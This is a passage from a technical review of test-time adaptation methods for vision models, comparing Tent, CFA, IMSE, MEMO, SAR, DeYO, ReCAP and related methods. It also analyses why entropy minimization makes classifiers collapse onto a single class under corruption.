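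This limited control suits many corruptions because they change an image's appearance but not the features that distinguish a dog from a cat. If fog reduces the standardized value of an edge feature from 1.2 to 0.6 in every image, doubling that feature's γ restores its influence, and β can correct a constant offset. Layer norm already cancels any change that multiplies all 768 features of a token by the same factor, so γ and β only have to correct changes in some features relative to others. They help less when a corruption affects each image differently, or when noise has destroyed a feature, since a larger γ would amplify the noise.

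The online benchmark cites an older hypothesis that a network's weight matrices hold information about the classes, while its normalization statistics hold information about the type of image. The hypothesis concerns the stored statistics of batch norm, so it applies to transformers only by analogy.

Adaptation may also change a network's features in ways that don't undo the corruption. Wang and colleagues compared a network's features on clean and noisy CIFAR-100 images. Re-estimating the batch statistics moved the noisy images' features closer to the clean ones. Tent moved them further from the clean ones but closer to the features of a network that had adapted using the true labels.

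### Batch, group and layer norm under harder conditions

In *Adapt in the Wild*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied how the type of normalization layer affects adaptation. They ran Tent on a ResNet-50 with batch norm, a ResNet-50 with group norm and a ViT-Base with layer norm, under small batches, mixed corruptions and class imbalance.

Each condition distorts batch statistics differently. A mean estimated from a few images is unreliable, a single mean fits a mixture of fog and noise poorly, and a batch full of bus images gives the mean for buses rather than for all classes.

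For the imbalance test, Niu and colleagues drew 100 images at each of 1,000 steps and made a different class dominant each time. They varied how strongly that class dominated, up to the extreme where the classes arrive one after another. The table gives accuracy at severity 5 before and after adaptation with Tent. The first two rows are averages over the 15 corruptions.

| Test stream | ResNet-50, batch norm | ResNet-50, group norm | ViT-Base, layer norm |
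|---|---|---|---|
| One image per update | 18.0% → 0.1% | 30.6% → 21.5% | 29.9% → 47.7% |
| One class after another | 18.0% → 2.1% | 30.6% → 22.0% | 29.9% → 47.3% |
| All 15 corruptions mixed | worse than adapting to each corruption separately | 30.6% → 13.4% | 29.9% → 16.5% |

The transformer's average accuracy rose in two of the three conditions, but its accuracy on some corruptions fell sharply. With one image per update, accuracy on shot noise fell from 6.7% to 1.0%, and on frost from 26.5% to 16.9%. When the classes arrived in order, accuracy on snow fell from 15.8% to 7.7%.

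Adapting to mixed corruptions lowered the transformer's accuracy at severity 5 but raised it from 53.8% to 70.2% at severity 3. The mixed stream is also 15 times as long as a stream with a single corruption, so the drop at severity 5 may come partly from the number of updates.

Tent can also fail on models with layer norm under easier conditions. Baek and colleagues adapted ViT-Base models with different pretrained weights to one corruption at a time. For a model pretrained to reconstruct hidden parts of images, Tent lowered accuracy on fog from 65.7% to 3.3%. For a model that started from CLIP weights and was then trained to classify ImageNet, it lowered accuracy on elastic distortion from 34.3% to 6.8%. Both models still gained accuracy on average. The corruptions that cause trouble therefore depend on the pretrained weights and are hard to predict from the architecture.

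The transformer differs from the two ResNets in much more than its normalization layers, so comparing it with them does not isolate the effect of normalization. The two ResNets are a closer match, and their results do not consistently favour group norm. With balanced classes and severe Gaussian noise, Tent worked on the batch-norm ResNet but did worse than no adaptation on the group-norm one. The loss also affects the comparison. With test-time training, which uses a self-supervised loss, the group-norm ResNet was more stable than the transformer, whose results varied widely with the order of the images.

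Results for single-image updates also conflict. In the online benchmark, Tent's error on ImageNet-C exceeded 95% for every corruption when a ViT-B/16 updated after each image, whereas Niu and colleagues measured a large average gain. The learning rate is a likely reason. Updating after each image means 50,000 updates for 50,000 images, compared with 782 for batches of 64, so the same step size can move the parameters much further. The original Tent recipe lowers the learning rate in proportion to the batch size.

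### Training other parts of the transformer

Kojima and colleagues tested whether to adapt only a transformer's layer norms. They compared Tent with their own method, CFA (class-conditional feature alignment). CFA is meant to make the features of corrupted images statistically similar to those of clean ones, and it does not use entropy.

Before deployment, CFA processes the clean training images and stores statistics of the features that enter the final classifier. These are the overall mean, two measures of the spread and shape of the distribution, and a mean for each class. During use, it computes the same statistics for each test batch, with the model's own predictions as class labels. The loss is

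L = L_all + λ L_class

L_all measures the distance between the overall statistics of clean and test images, and L_class measures the distance between their class means. CFA needs the stored statistics at deployment, but not the training images. Someone with only a downloaded checkpoint cannot compute these statistics, so CFA has a requirement that Tent does not.

The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-C at severity 5 for a ViT-B/16 that scored 38.1% without adaptation.

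| Parameters changed | Number | Tent | CFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class token | 768 | 40.6% | 41.8% |
| Layer norms | 38,400 | 49.4% | 56.1% |
| All except the classification head | about 86 million | 43.8% | 58.2% |
| All | about 86 million | 40.9% | 58.2% |

Tent works best when it changes only the layer norms, while CFA gains slightly from changing more. Kojima and colleagues found the same pattern on the larger ViT-L/16. Many changes to a large set of weights can lower entropy, including harmful ones, and restricting which parameters can change rules out most of these changes. CFA needs this restriction less because the clean statistics give it a fixed target.

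Updating all parameters raised the transformer's accuracy slightly, from 38.1% to 40.9%, although the original Tent experiments had suggested that this never improves on the frozen model. CFA's advantage over Tent depends on the checkpoint. For a ViT-Base with a frozen accuracy of 51.0%, Baek and colleagues reported 62.8% with Tent and 62.4% with CFA.

Baek and colleagues' own method, IMSE, adapts the weight matrices themselves but changes only a few numbers in each. It uses the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple parts:

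W = Σ_i σ_i u_i v_iᵀ

Each part responds to one input direction v_i and produces an output in the direction u_i, and the singular value σ_i sets its strength. IMSE keeps the directions fixed and changes only the strengths. A ViT-Base has four large matrices in each of its 12 blocks, and each matrix has 768 singular values. IMSE therefore trains 12 × 4 × 768 = 36,864 numbers, slightly fewer than Tent does.

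With these parameters, accuracy reached 69.0%. Part of the gain comes from an extra loss term that encourages each component to respond differently to different tokens. Without this term, IMSE still reached 67.8%, compared with 63.6% for SAR, a more stable method related to Tent and the source of IMSE's other safeguards. The choice of parameters therefore seems to account for much of the improvement, though differences in tuning may contribute.

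The largest singular values matter most. Changing only the top 20% gave 67.7%, compared with 64.7% for the bottom 20%. Layer norms are a convenient place to adapt a transformer, but adapting a similar number of parameters elsewhere can work better.

### Prompts and augmented views

A prompt is an additional input that steers a model whose weights stay fixed. For CLIP, it is the text around the class name, such as "A photo of a". CLIP turns these words into vectors before its text encoder processes them, and test-time prompt tuning (TPT) trains these vectors.

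For each test image, TPT creates several randomly altered copies, called augmented views, and discards those with high prediction entropy. It averages the class probabilities over the remaining views and adjusts the prompt to lower the entropy of that average. CLIP then classifies the image with the adjusted prompt. Adjusting the prompt changes the vectors that represent the classes but not the vector that represents the image, so TPT cannot repair image features that a corruption has damaged.

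Vision transformers can also take prompts, which are extra tokens placed next to the image patches. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classes FOA as a prompt-based method. FOA tunes its prompts without backpropagation. This kind of search scores several candidate prompts using only forward passes, then bases the next candidates on the best ones. Methods like this can run on hardware that supports inference but not training. FOA also shifts the model's internal activations directly. According to the survey, prompts in general have limited capacity and can be sensitive to their starting values.

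MEMO uses augmented views to adapt the model itself to a single image. With N views, it minimizes the entropy of their average prediction, known as marginal entropy:

p̄ = (1/N) Σ_i p_i, L = H(p̄)

Tent averages the entropies of predictions for different images, while MEMO averages the predictions for several views of the same image and takes the entropy of that average. Suppose a two-class model predicts probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for one view, and 0.1 and 0.9 for another. Each prediction has an entropy of 0.33, so the average entropy is also 0.33. But the average prediction is 0.5 and 0.5, which has an entropy of 0.69. To reduce that entropy, the model has to make its predictions for the two views agree and also become more confident. This is a more useful signal for a single image than the entropy of one prediction, which the model could lower just by becoming more confident in its first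 answer.

MEMO is episodic, meaning it restores the original weights after each image. Errors therefore cannot build up and image order has no effect, but the model also learns nothing from earlier images. In *Adapt in the Wild*, MEMO raised a ViT-Base's accuracy from 29.9% to 39.1%, with gains on all 15 corruptions. By comparison, Tent reached 47.7% with one image per update but fell to 16.5% on mixed corruptions.

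### Computing cost

MEMO is stable but slow. Niu and colleagues timed several methods on 50,000 images with Gaussian noise, using a ResNet-50 with group norm on one V100 graphics processor. They included DDA, which leaves the classifier unchanged and uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to clean up each image first.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
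| Tent | 50,000 | 50,000 | 110 seconds |
| Test-time training | 1,050,000 | 1,000,000 | 3,600 seconds |
| MEMO | 3,250,000 | 3,200,000 | 55,980 seconds |
| DDA | 100,000, plus 50,000 diffusion runs | none | 146,220 seconds |

Tent took about 2 milliseconds per image, while MEMO took more than a second, or 15.5 hours in total. MEMO needs about 65 times as many passes as Tent but took 509 times as long. Creating the augmented views and handling images one at a time probably explain much of the remaining difference. DDA took more than 40 hours. It helped on average, but on the ViT-Base it lowered accuracy on fog from 47.4% to 34.8%.

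In tests by Baek and colleagues on a ViT-Base, using an A6000 processor, Tent took 0.31 seconds per batch of 64 images, or about four minutes for 50,000 images. The version of IMSE for changing conditions took 0.99 seconds per batch, or about 13 minutes in total. CoTTA, which updates all 86 million parameters and averages predictions over augmented views, took 2.52 seconds per batch, or about 33 minutes.

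Although Tent updates few parameters, the time saved is limited because the gradient still has to pass back through all 12 blocks to reach the first layer norm. The model also has to keep intermediate results in memory for this backward pass. The main saving is in storage. At four bytes per number, a copy of the original scales and shifts takes about 150 kilobytes, compared with 330 megabytes for the whole model, so the frozen model can be restored with almost no extra storage.

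## How entropy minimization makes a model predict a single class

When Tent ruins a model, the model often ends up predicting the same class for nearly every image. The entropy loss does not prevent this, because a model that predicts "geyser" with certainty every time has an entropy of zero, the lowest possible. *ZeroSiam* lists this among the shortcuts that lower entropy without generalizing. But the same loss often improves a model, so an explanation has to account for both outcomes.

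*Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (Nielen, Ambekar et al., 2026) traces the failure to a bias that exists before the first update. According to the paper, corruption pushes the features of different classes together while the classifier stays fixed, so the model predicts one class far too often. Entropy minimization makes those predictions more confident and shifts uncertain predictions for images with similar features toward the same class. Each update increases the bias that the next one starts from, until the model predicts that class for nearly every image.

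### The bias before the first update

Training usually groups the images of each class into a fairly compact region of feature space, and the classification layer sets the boundaries between these regions. Tent does not change the classification layer, so these boundaries stay fixed. Corruption moves the images in feature space, and some classes end up partly inside a neighbouring class's region.

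Nielen and colleagues counted how often a ResNet-50 with group norm predicted each class before and after adapting with Tent, on images held out from adaptation. Two of their tests used ImageNet-C, and the other two used microscope images of lymph node tissue from breast cancer patients at five hospitals, which differ in their stains, scanners and laboratory procedures. In these two, the model learned to separate tumour from normal tissue on images from hospital 2, then adapted to images from hospital 4 or 5.

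| Test | Class | True share | Predicted share before Tent | Predicted share after Tent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, severity 3 | Christmas stocking | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Fog, severity 5 | geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |
| Hospital 2 to hospital 4 | tumour | 50.2% | 37.2% | 47.6% |
| Hospital 2 to hospital 5 | tumour | 50.4% | 15.0% | 0.0% |

In severe fog, the model classified a quarter of the images as "geyser" before adaptation, perhaps because foggy photographs look like photographs of steam. Tent raised the share to 99.3%. Under the milder noise, the model did not over-predict any class by much before adaptation, and no class came to dominate its predictions afterward.

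At hospital 5, the unadapted model had a balanced accuracy of 64%, which is the average of its accuracy on tumour images and on normal ones. It labelled 15% of the images as tumour. Together, these figures imply that it correctly classified about 29% of the tumour images and 99% of the normal ones. Roughly seven in ten tumour images were therefore on the wrong side of the decision boundary before adaptation, and after adaptation the model missed every tumour.

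An initial bias does not always lead to prediction collapse. At hospital 4, the model also predicted too few tumours, but Tent corrected most of the error. Nielen and colleagues do not give a level of bias above which adaptation fails, and four cases are too few to estimate one.

Vision transformers can fail in the same way. On a substantial fraction of the 20 hospital pairs, Tent reduced the balanced accuracy of a ViT-B/16 to about 50%, which is chance level for two classes. The average over all pairs still rose slightly, from 87.0% to 87.4%, so these failures are not visible in it.

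The fog example does not apply to every model. When Niu and colleagues adapted a ViT-Base to severe fog with shuffled classes, its accuracy rose from about 47% to 66%. The same model collapsed on shot noise, snow and frost.

### Why corruption favours particular classes

The best measurements of how features move closer together come from CLIP. *Mint* (Bao, Deng and He, 2025) computed two variances of CLIP's image vectors. Within-class variance is the average squared distance between an image and the mean of its class. Between-class variance is the average squared distance between each class mean and the mean of all images. Both shrank as corruption became more severe, which is known as feature compression. Across the clean version of CIFAR-100 and all 75 corrupted versions, between-class variance had a correlation of 0.98 with accuracy.

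Bao and colleagues explain the effect with a simplified two-class model, in which an image's features have four parts:

- a class signal, +μ for one class and −μ for the other
- content unrelated to the class, such as the background, with squared length d_irr
- a component s·δ, which the corruption adds to every image alike
- random noise with squared length s²·d_noise

Here s is the severity of the corruption. CLIP rescales every image vector to length one, so a larger corruption component leaves less room for the class signal. With many images, the between-class variance approaches

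V = ‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + d_irr + s²‖δ‖² + s²·d_noise)

Suppose ‖μ‖², d_irr and ‖δ‖² are each 4 and d_noise is 1. The variance is then 0.50 without corruption, 0.31 at s = 1 and 0.14 at s = 2.

Compression alone makes classes harder to tell apart without favoring any one of them, but the shared component δ can favor one. If a corruption moves every image vector in the same direction, the classes whose text vectors point that way score higher on every image.

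Kang and Guo (2026), in *CAMA*, prove a version of this step for CLIP-type models. Their first proposition assumes that all the image vectors in a batch, scaled to length one, lie within a distance ε of a single direction u. Let k* be the class whose text vector is closest to u, and let ρ be its lead in cosine similarity over the runner-up. If ρ is greater than 2ε, then the average probability of k* over the batch satisfies

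p̄_k* ≥ 1 − (K − 1) · exp(−(ρ − 2ε)/τ)

K is the number of classes and τ is the temperature, which is 0.01 for a model that multiplies its similarities by 100. The proof uses the fact that moving from u to any image vector changes each similarity by at most ε, so the lead of k* over another class shrinks by at most 2ε.

With ten classes, ρ = 0.10 and ε = 0.02, the remaining lead is at least 0.06, or 6 in logits. The favoured class then has at least 1 − 9 × exp(−6), or 97.8%, of the average prediction. With a thousand classes, the same numbers give a negative bound, which is uninformative. The lead would have to exceed 6.9 logits for the bound to be positive.

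Real corruptions do not compress features enough to satisfy the premise. On CIFAR-10 images with severe Gaussian noise, Kang and Guo measured a mean cosine similarity of 0.92 between the image vectors of a CLIP ViT-B/16, up from 0.79 on clean images. At 0.92, some image vector must lie at least 0.29 from u, for any choice of u. The proposition would then need a lead ρ above 0.57, equivalent to 57 logits, and a model with such a lead would give every noisy image the same answer with near certainty. CLIP does not do this before adaptation, since its accuracy averaged 43.7% on the CIFAR-10-C corruptions where Tent later collapsed, and a constant answer would score 10%. Real corruptions therefore bias the model only partly toward one class, and the updates must strengthen that bias until the model collapses.

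### How updates strengthen the favoured class

An example shows how a partial bias can grow. Suppose a pathology model classifies 85% of images as normal and 15% as tumour. Let m be the logit for "normal" minus the logit for "tumour", and suppose m is +1 for every image classified as normal and −1 for every image classified as tumour. Suppose also that an update can only change m by the same amount for every image.

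With two classes, the entropy gradient from the earlier derivation pushes m by m·p(1 − p), where p is the probability of "normal". This equals +0.197 for each image in the larger group and −0.197 for each image in the smaller one. The average push is 0.85 × 0.197 − 0.15 × 0.197 = +0.138. With a step size of 1, the updates go as follows:

| Updates so far | m, larger group | m, smaller group | Next change in m |
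|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | +0.138 |
| 2 | 1.29 | −0.71 | +0.162 |
| 4 | 1.62 | −0.38 | +0.176 |
| 6 | 1.98 | −0.02 | +0.179 |
| 7 | 2.15 | +0.15 | +0.176 |

After seven updates, the model classifies every image as normal. The steps grow at first because the smaller group of images offsets less of each update as its predictions become uncertain. Once an image's prediction switches to normal, that image adds to the shift toward normal.

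Predictions switch to a single class only because all images share the model's parameters. Kang and Guo prove that a small entropy-minimizing step taken directly on one image's logits raises the top class's logit more than that of any lower-ranked class, so without shared parameters, each image's predicted class would stay the same.

The example leaves out how adaptation can help. Because its model has only one adjustable number, any initial imbalance eventually leads it to predict a single class, whereas the real model corrected its bias at hospital 4. A real network can also lower entropy by moving the two groups apart. Nielen and colleagues argue that this fails once the classes have merged. Similar images receive similar gradients, so entropy minimization tightens the merged region as a single cluster on one side of the boundary.

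A second proposition from Kang and Guo describes the end of the process. If every image in a batch ranks the same class k* first, and the mean entropy of the batch is L, then

p̄_k* ≥ exp(−L)

The proof uses the fact that a prediction's entropy H is at least −log p_top, so its top probability p_top is at least exp(−H). Averaging over the batch gives the result, because the mean of exp(−H) is at least exp(−mean H). At a mean entropy of 1, the favoured class holds at least 37% of the average prediction. This minimum rises to about 90% at a mean entropy of 0.1 and 99% at 0.01.

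The proposition needs its premise about rankings because a model can have low entropy without predicting a single class. If a hundred images fell evenly into ten classes, the prediction for each image could have an entropy of 0.1 and every class would still hold about 10% of the average prediction. The proposition applies only after one class already leads on every image, and it does not explain how a model with a partial bias reaches that point.

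### Collapse across CLIP-type models

Kang and Guo tested seven models that match images with text, and counted a run as collapsed when one class received more than half of the predictions. Corruption compressed the features of all seven models, and Tent collapsed on six. The table covers four of the six and averages each model's results over the CIFAR-10-C corruptions on which it collapsed. Each class makes up 10% of the images. SigLIP and EVA-CLIP are relatives of CLIP. SigLIP uses a different training loss, and EVA-CLIP uses a different training recipe. The first three models in the table use vision transformers.

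| Model | Mean cosine between images, before → after Tent | Share of top class after Tent | Accuracy, before → after Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.91 → 0.92 | 80.1% | 43.7% → 23.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.87 → 0.89 | 76.9% | 40.6% → 26.4% |
| EVA-CLIP B/16 | 0.70 → 0.93 | 60.7% | 73.8% → 44.2% |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 0.88 → 0.93 | 95.8% | 35.1% → 12.1% |

The exception was MetaCLIP, which has the same ViT-B/16 architecture as CLIP but was trained on differently selected data. Tent raised MetaCLIP's mean accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 75.9% to 84.5%.

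Tent harmed CLIP ViT-B/16 mainly on the corruptions with the strongest compression. The noise corruptions had mean cosines of 0.90 to 0.92, and Tent cut accuracy on them from 44.7% to 24.0%. The weather corruptions had mean cosines of 0.82 to 0.85, and Tent raised accuracy on them from 76.5% to 84.8%. On Gaussian noise, Tent did worse than the frozen model at severity 2 and above.

The compression account fits the measurements less well across models. EVA-CLIP collapsed from a starting cosine of 0.70, lower than CLIP's value on clean images, so no single level of compression predicts collapse for all models. In CLIP ViT-B/16, the cosine hardly changed during adaptation even though one class came to dominate the predictions. Compression may matter in that model mainly as a starting condition, with most of the later change occurring in the predictions.

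### Gradients and features during collapse

Niu and colleagues tracked the gradient norm, or length of the gradient, of a ResNet-50 with group norm as it adapted to Gaussian noise. At severity 3, the model kept working and the gradient norm stayed in a stable range. At severity 5, the gradient norm rose sharply as the model began to collapse, then fell almost to zero.

The pathology example shows the same pattern in a much milder form. The update step grows while predictions shift toward the larger group's class, because the gradients from different images cancel less, and then shrinks as every prediction approaches certainty. A collapsed model tends to stay collapsed because its predictions on almost every new image are nearly certain, so the gradient is close to zero and entropy minimization barely changes the model.

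Niu and colleagues also tracked two properties of the features that enter the classification layer. Feature redundancy measures how strongly different features vary together:

R = (1/(D − 1)) Σ_{i≠j} C_ij²

D is the number of features, and C_ij is the correlation between features i and j across the batch. Redundancy is zero when no two features are correlated. When redundancy is high, many features duplicate each other and the model has less information for separating classes.

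Feature inequity measures how far the features lean towards particular classes. One averages the feature vectors of a batch and passes the result through the classification layer, which gives the probabilities p′. Inequity is the gap between their entropy and the maximum:

I = log K − H(p′)

An average over many classes should not resemble any one of them, so p′ should be nearly uniform and the inequity I should be close to zero. With three classes and p′ = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the maximum entropy is ln 3 ≈ 1.10 and the entropy of p′ is about 0.90, so I ≈ 0.20. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, I can reach ln 1000 ≈ 6.91.

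More severe noise raised both measures before any adaptation. On a ViT-Base, redundancy rose by 3.1 between severities 1 and 2, but by 97.9 between severities 4 and 5. Niu and colleagues then followed both measures during adaptation on the two architectures:

| | ResNet-50 with group norm, Gaussian noise | ViT-Base, shot noise |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy, severity 5 | stable at first, then a steep rise at collapse | falls while accuracy improves, then a steep rise at collapse |
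| Inequity, severity 5 | accelerating growth early on, then a steep rise | accelerating growth early on, before collapse |
| Redundancy, severity 3 | stable | falls steadily |
| Inequity, severity 3 | stable | low and stable |

The feature measurements therefore hold for both models, but there is less evidence on gradients for the transformer. Niu and colleagues report that their stabilizing methods together keep ViT-Base's gradient norm in its normal range on shot noise, which suggests that the norm leaves that range without them.

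If the initial bias drives the collapse, a model should usually collapse into the class that its features favoured at the start. Niu and colleagues compared the two classes. On ViT-Base, the classes matched for shot noise (class 971) and frost (class 728), but not for snow, where the features first favoured class 917 and the model collapsed into class 562. On the ResNet-50 with group norm, the classes matched for fog (class 974). Class 974 is "geyser" in the usual ImageNet numbering, the same class that Nielen and colleagues found. The initial bias therefore predicts the final class well but not perfectly.

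The snow result also shows that average accuracy can hide a collapse. Tent's accuracy over the whole snow stream was 19.7%, above the frozen model's 16%, even though the adapted model ended up predicting a single class. Correct answers from before the collapse kept the average up. For this reason, Nielen and colleagues used held-out images in their hospital tests to measure the model in its final state.

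### Whether the explanations conflict

Feature compression helps explain where prediction bias comes from, but the two findings rest on different evidence. The compression measurements come from CLIP-type models, while Nielen and colleagues show merging clusters mainly through two-dimensional maps of a ResNet's features, and such maps can distort distances. Their counts of predicted classes are firmer evidence. For transformers trained as ordinary classifiers, the closest evidence is a similar map by Niu and colleagues, in which Tent gathered a ViT-Base's features for snowy images into one large, dense cluster.

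Niu and colleagues attribute collapse partly to noisy images whose large gradients disrupt the model. Nielen and colleagues argue instead that collapse causes the large gradients. They measured the gradient norm that each image produced in an unadapted ResNet-50 with group norm, ranked the images by it, and ran Tent separately on different parts of the ranking. Accuracy was about the same for every part. Using only images with small initial gradients did not prevent failure in settings where Tent normally fails, and using only images with large ones did no harm where it normally works.

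This result is strong evidence that a fixed group of bad images does not cause the collapse, but it does not rule out large gradients as a cause. An image's gradient changes as the model changes, so one that starts small may become large later. Niu and colleagues also tried limiting the gradient norm on a ViT-Base adapting to shot noise, with the classes arriving in order. The model still collapsed with a limit of 1.0. A limit of 0.1 prevented collapse but left accuracy only slightly above that of the frozen model. Large updates therefore seem to speed up a collapse that something else causes.

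An experiment by Niu and colleagues suggests that the collapse to a single class originates in the model's initial state. Before running Tent on a ResNet-50 with group norm, they took a few steps to reduce feature redundancy and inequity, each on a random batch. The images had severe Gaussian noise and arrived one class after another. The frozen model scored 17.9%.

| Preparatory steps | Accuracy with Tent |
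|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6% |
| 2 | 5.1% |
| 4 | 16.3% |
| 6 | 33.5% |

Tent itself did not change, so the different result came from the better starting state. The preparatory steps also adapt the model and may have helped in other ways, but results from DSBR support the same explanation. DSBR targets only the bias, by giving less weight to over-predicted classes, and it prevented the collapse in fog.

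The drift that Press and colleagues observed, in which clusters gradually move away from the training embeddings, appears to be a different failure from collapse. Clusters can drift while staying separate, so a model can lose accuracy and still predict many classes. Drift also develops more slowly. In the fog test, predictions concentrated on one class within a few hundred batches, while Press and colleagues followed their models for up to 50,000 updates. A model that escapes early collapse could still drift later. Researchers have not tracked both processes in the same vision transformer, so it is unknown how often one leads to the other.

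## Filtering out harmful images and smoothing the updates

Tent updates the model on every image in the stream, even when the prediction is close to a guess. Several methods keep Tent's entropy loss and adapt only the normalization layers, but they restrict which images contribute to an update or make each update less sensitive to harmful images. Four of them, EATA, SAR, DeYO and ReCAP, have results on the same vision transformer.

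### EATA: a limit on entropy

EATA (2022) classifies every image but learns only from those with a prediction entropy below 0.4 ln K, where K is the number of classes. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the limit is 2.76, about the entropy of a prediction split evenly among 16 classes. With two classes, the limit is 0.28, and a prediction falls below it only if the leading class has a probability above 92%. The rule therefore requires much more confidence from a two-class model, such as a tumour detector, than from an ImageNet classifier.

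A limit on the gradient norm would target disruptive images more directly. Niu and colleagues argue that no single limit would work, because gradients vary in scale across models and corruptions. A limit on entropy is easier to set because entropy has a known range. On a ResNet-50 with group norm, they found that an entropy limit removes some of the images with large gradients. It misses others because some fairly confident predictions also produce large gradients.

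EATA also skips redundant images, whose predictions closely resemble those it has already learned from. Finally, it penalizes changes to important parameters:

L = L_entropy + λ Σ_i F_i (θ_i − θ_i⁰)²

θ_i⁰ is the pretrained value of parameter i, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. F_i is the Fisher information, an estimate of how strongly the model's predictions depend on that parameter. Estimating it requires some clean images, which Tent does not need.

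The penalty protects accuracy on clean images and does little for corrupted ones. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (Hwang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) cites EATA's original results on CIFAR-10-C, where the error was 19.7% with the penalty and 19.4% without it.

### SAR: a search for flat regions

SAR, which Niu and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the same entropy limit and adds a defence against the large gradients that remain. Let θ stand for the scales and shifts of the normalization layers, and L(θ) for the average entropy of the images that pass the filter. SAR minimizes the highest entropy that any small change ε to the parameters could produce:

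min_θ max_{‖ε‖ ≤ ρ} L(θ + ε)

The inner maximum is high wherever the loss rises steeply nearby, even if L(θ) itself is low. SAR therefore moves the weights towards flat regions, where one bad update changes the loss very little.

Finding the exact maximum for every batch would take too long, so SAR approximates the loss near θ by a straight line. With g = ∇L(θ),

L(θ + ε) ≈ L(θ) + ε · g

Among all changes of length ρ, the one in the direction of g raises this expression most:

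ε̂ = ρ g / ‖g‖

Substituting ε̂ gives L(θ + ε̂) ≈ L(θ) + ρ‖g‖, so to a first approximation, SAR minimizes entropy plus a penalty on the gradient norm.

An update takes four steps:

1. Compute the gradient g on the images that pass the filter.
2. Move the parameters temporarily to θ + ε̂.
3. Compute the gradient again at that point.
4. Return to θ and take the actual step with the second gradient: θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ + ε̂).

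The formula treats ε̂ as a constant, which avoids computing second derivatives. Niu and colleagues set ρ to 0.05.

SAR also tracks a moving average of the entropy loss and resets the scales and shifts to their original values if the average falls below 0.2, because a collapsed model's predictions have almost no entropy. The reset triggered only three times in all of Niu and colleagues' experiments. It can also miss a failure. Hwang and colleagues found that on a ResNet-50 with group norm, SAR's accuracy on elastic distortion fell to 13.9%, below the frozen model's, without triggering a reset.

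Niu and colleagues added the three parts one at a time on a ViT-Base, with ImageNet-C at severity 5:

| Parts in use | One class after another | Mixed corruptions | One image per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Tent) | 47.3% | 16.5% | 47.7% |
| Entropy limit | 53.1% | 55.2% | 50.5% |
| Entropy limit and flat-region step | 54.5% | 57.1% | 55.7% |
| All three (SAR) | 58.0% | 57.1% | 56.3% |

The entropy limit accounts for nearly all the improvement on mixed corruptions. With one image per update, the flat-region step adds more than the limit does, perhaps because a single image can produce an erratic gradient. The reset matters most when classes arrive in order, and Niu and colleagues attribute its effect to a few failures, such as the one on snow. A 3.5-point gain in the average over 15 corruptions is equivalent to a gain of about 52 points on one of them.

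The second gradient adds computation only for images that pass the filter. When a ResNet-50 with group norm ran SAR on 50,000 images with severe Gaussian noise, 12,710 passed, and SAR took 115 seconds compared with 110 for Tent. But when Hwang and colleagues updated the same architecture after every image, SAR took 12.0 hours for all 15 corruptions, compared with 2.8 for Tent. SAR was slower on brightness than on Gaussian noise, probably because more images passed the filter.

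### DeYO and ReCAP: tests beyond entropy

A confident prediction may be based on the wrong evidence. For example, a model may predict "cow" because the picture contains grass. DeYO therefore also tests whether a prediction depends on the object's shape. It cuts the image into patches, shuffles them and classifies the scrambled copy, which keeps local colours and textures but loses the overall shape.

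Suppose the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.80 on the original image. If this falls to 0.20 on the scrambled copy, the prediction depended on shape, and DeYO may learn from the image if it also meets an entropy limit. DeYO skips the image if the probability falls only to 0.75, because the prediction depended little on shape. The shape test requires one extra forward pass.

ReCAP considers the image's position in feature space and a small region around it. It checks for local consistency, meaning that the prediction should stay much the same throughout the region. This favours predictions far from every class boundary. The region's size depends on how much each feature normally varies. ReCAP's developers supply these values for ImageNet, but Hwang and colleagues had to compute them from clean training images for CIFAR. Someone with only a downloaded checkpoint for another task could not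 compute them.

### Results on the same vision transformer

Niu and colleagues compared the methods on a ViT-Base. Their later method, SAR², which adds terms that keep the features balanced, scores higher than all of these methods.

| Method | One class after another, severity 5 | One image per update, severity 5 | Mixed corruptions, severity 5 | Mixed corruptions, severity 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
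| Frozen model | 29.9% | 29.9% | 29.9% | 53.8% |
| Tent | 47.3% | 47.7% | 16.5% | 70.2% |
| EATA | 49.9% | 46.6% | 55.7% | 69.6% |
| SAR | 58.0% | 56.3% | 57.1% | 70.7% |
| DeYO | 62.3% | 64.4% | 59.4% | 72.1% |
| ReCAP | 63.0% | 65.7% | 59.4% | 72.1% |

Filtering mainly protects against severe corruption. On mixed corruptions at severity 5, where Tent fails, every filtering method scores at least 25 points above the frozen model. At severity 3, where Tent already works well, the best filtering methods add only 1.9 points.

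The next table shows some of the results by corruption when classes arrive in order. SAR's value for shot noise is inferred from its average.

| Corruption | Frozen | Tent | EATA | SAR | DeYO | ReCAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 9.4% | 32.7% | 35.9% | 46.5% | 53.5% | 53.1% |
| Shot noise | 6.7% | 1.4% | 34.6% | about 42% | 36.0% | 38.5% |
| Zoom blur | 27.0% | 52.2% | 47.7% | 54.8% | 46.2% | 60.7% |
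| Snow | 15.8% | 7.7% | 56.5% | 53.6% | 67.6% | 67.8% |
| Frost | 26.3% | 12.0% | 55.4% | 46.2% | 66.0% | 66.3% |
| Contrast | 43.9% | 66.1% | 21.7% | 66.2% | 66.7% | 66.8% |

Gaussian noise and shot noise both make an image grainy, but Tent more than triples accuracy on Gaussian noise and eliminates almost all of it on shot noise. Testing Tent only on Gaussian noise would not have revealed this failure.

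Tent is more accurate than EATA on 10 of the 15 corruptions, but its average is lower because it fails on shot noise, snow and frost. EATA fails on contrast, where its accuracy is half the frozen model's. SAR, DeYO and ReCAP improve on the frozen model for every corruption.

SAR's results also vary between runs. The standard deviation of its overall average was 0.5 points, but it was 7.1 on snow, 3.5 on frost and 3.0 on Gaussian noise.

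### NCTTA: alignment with the classifier's weights

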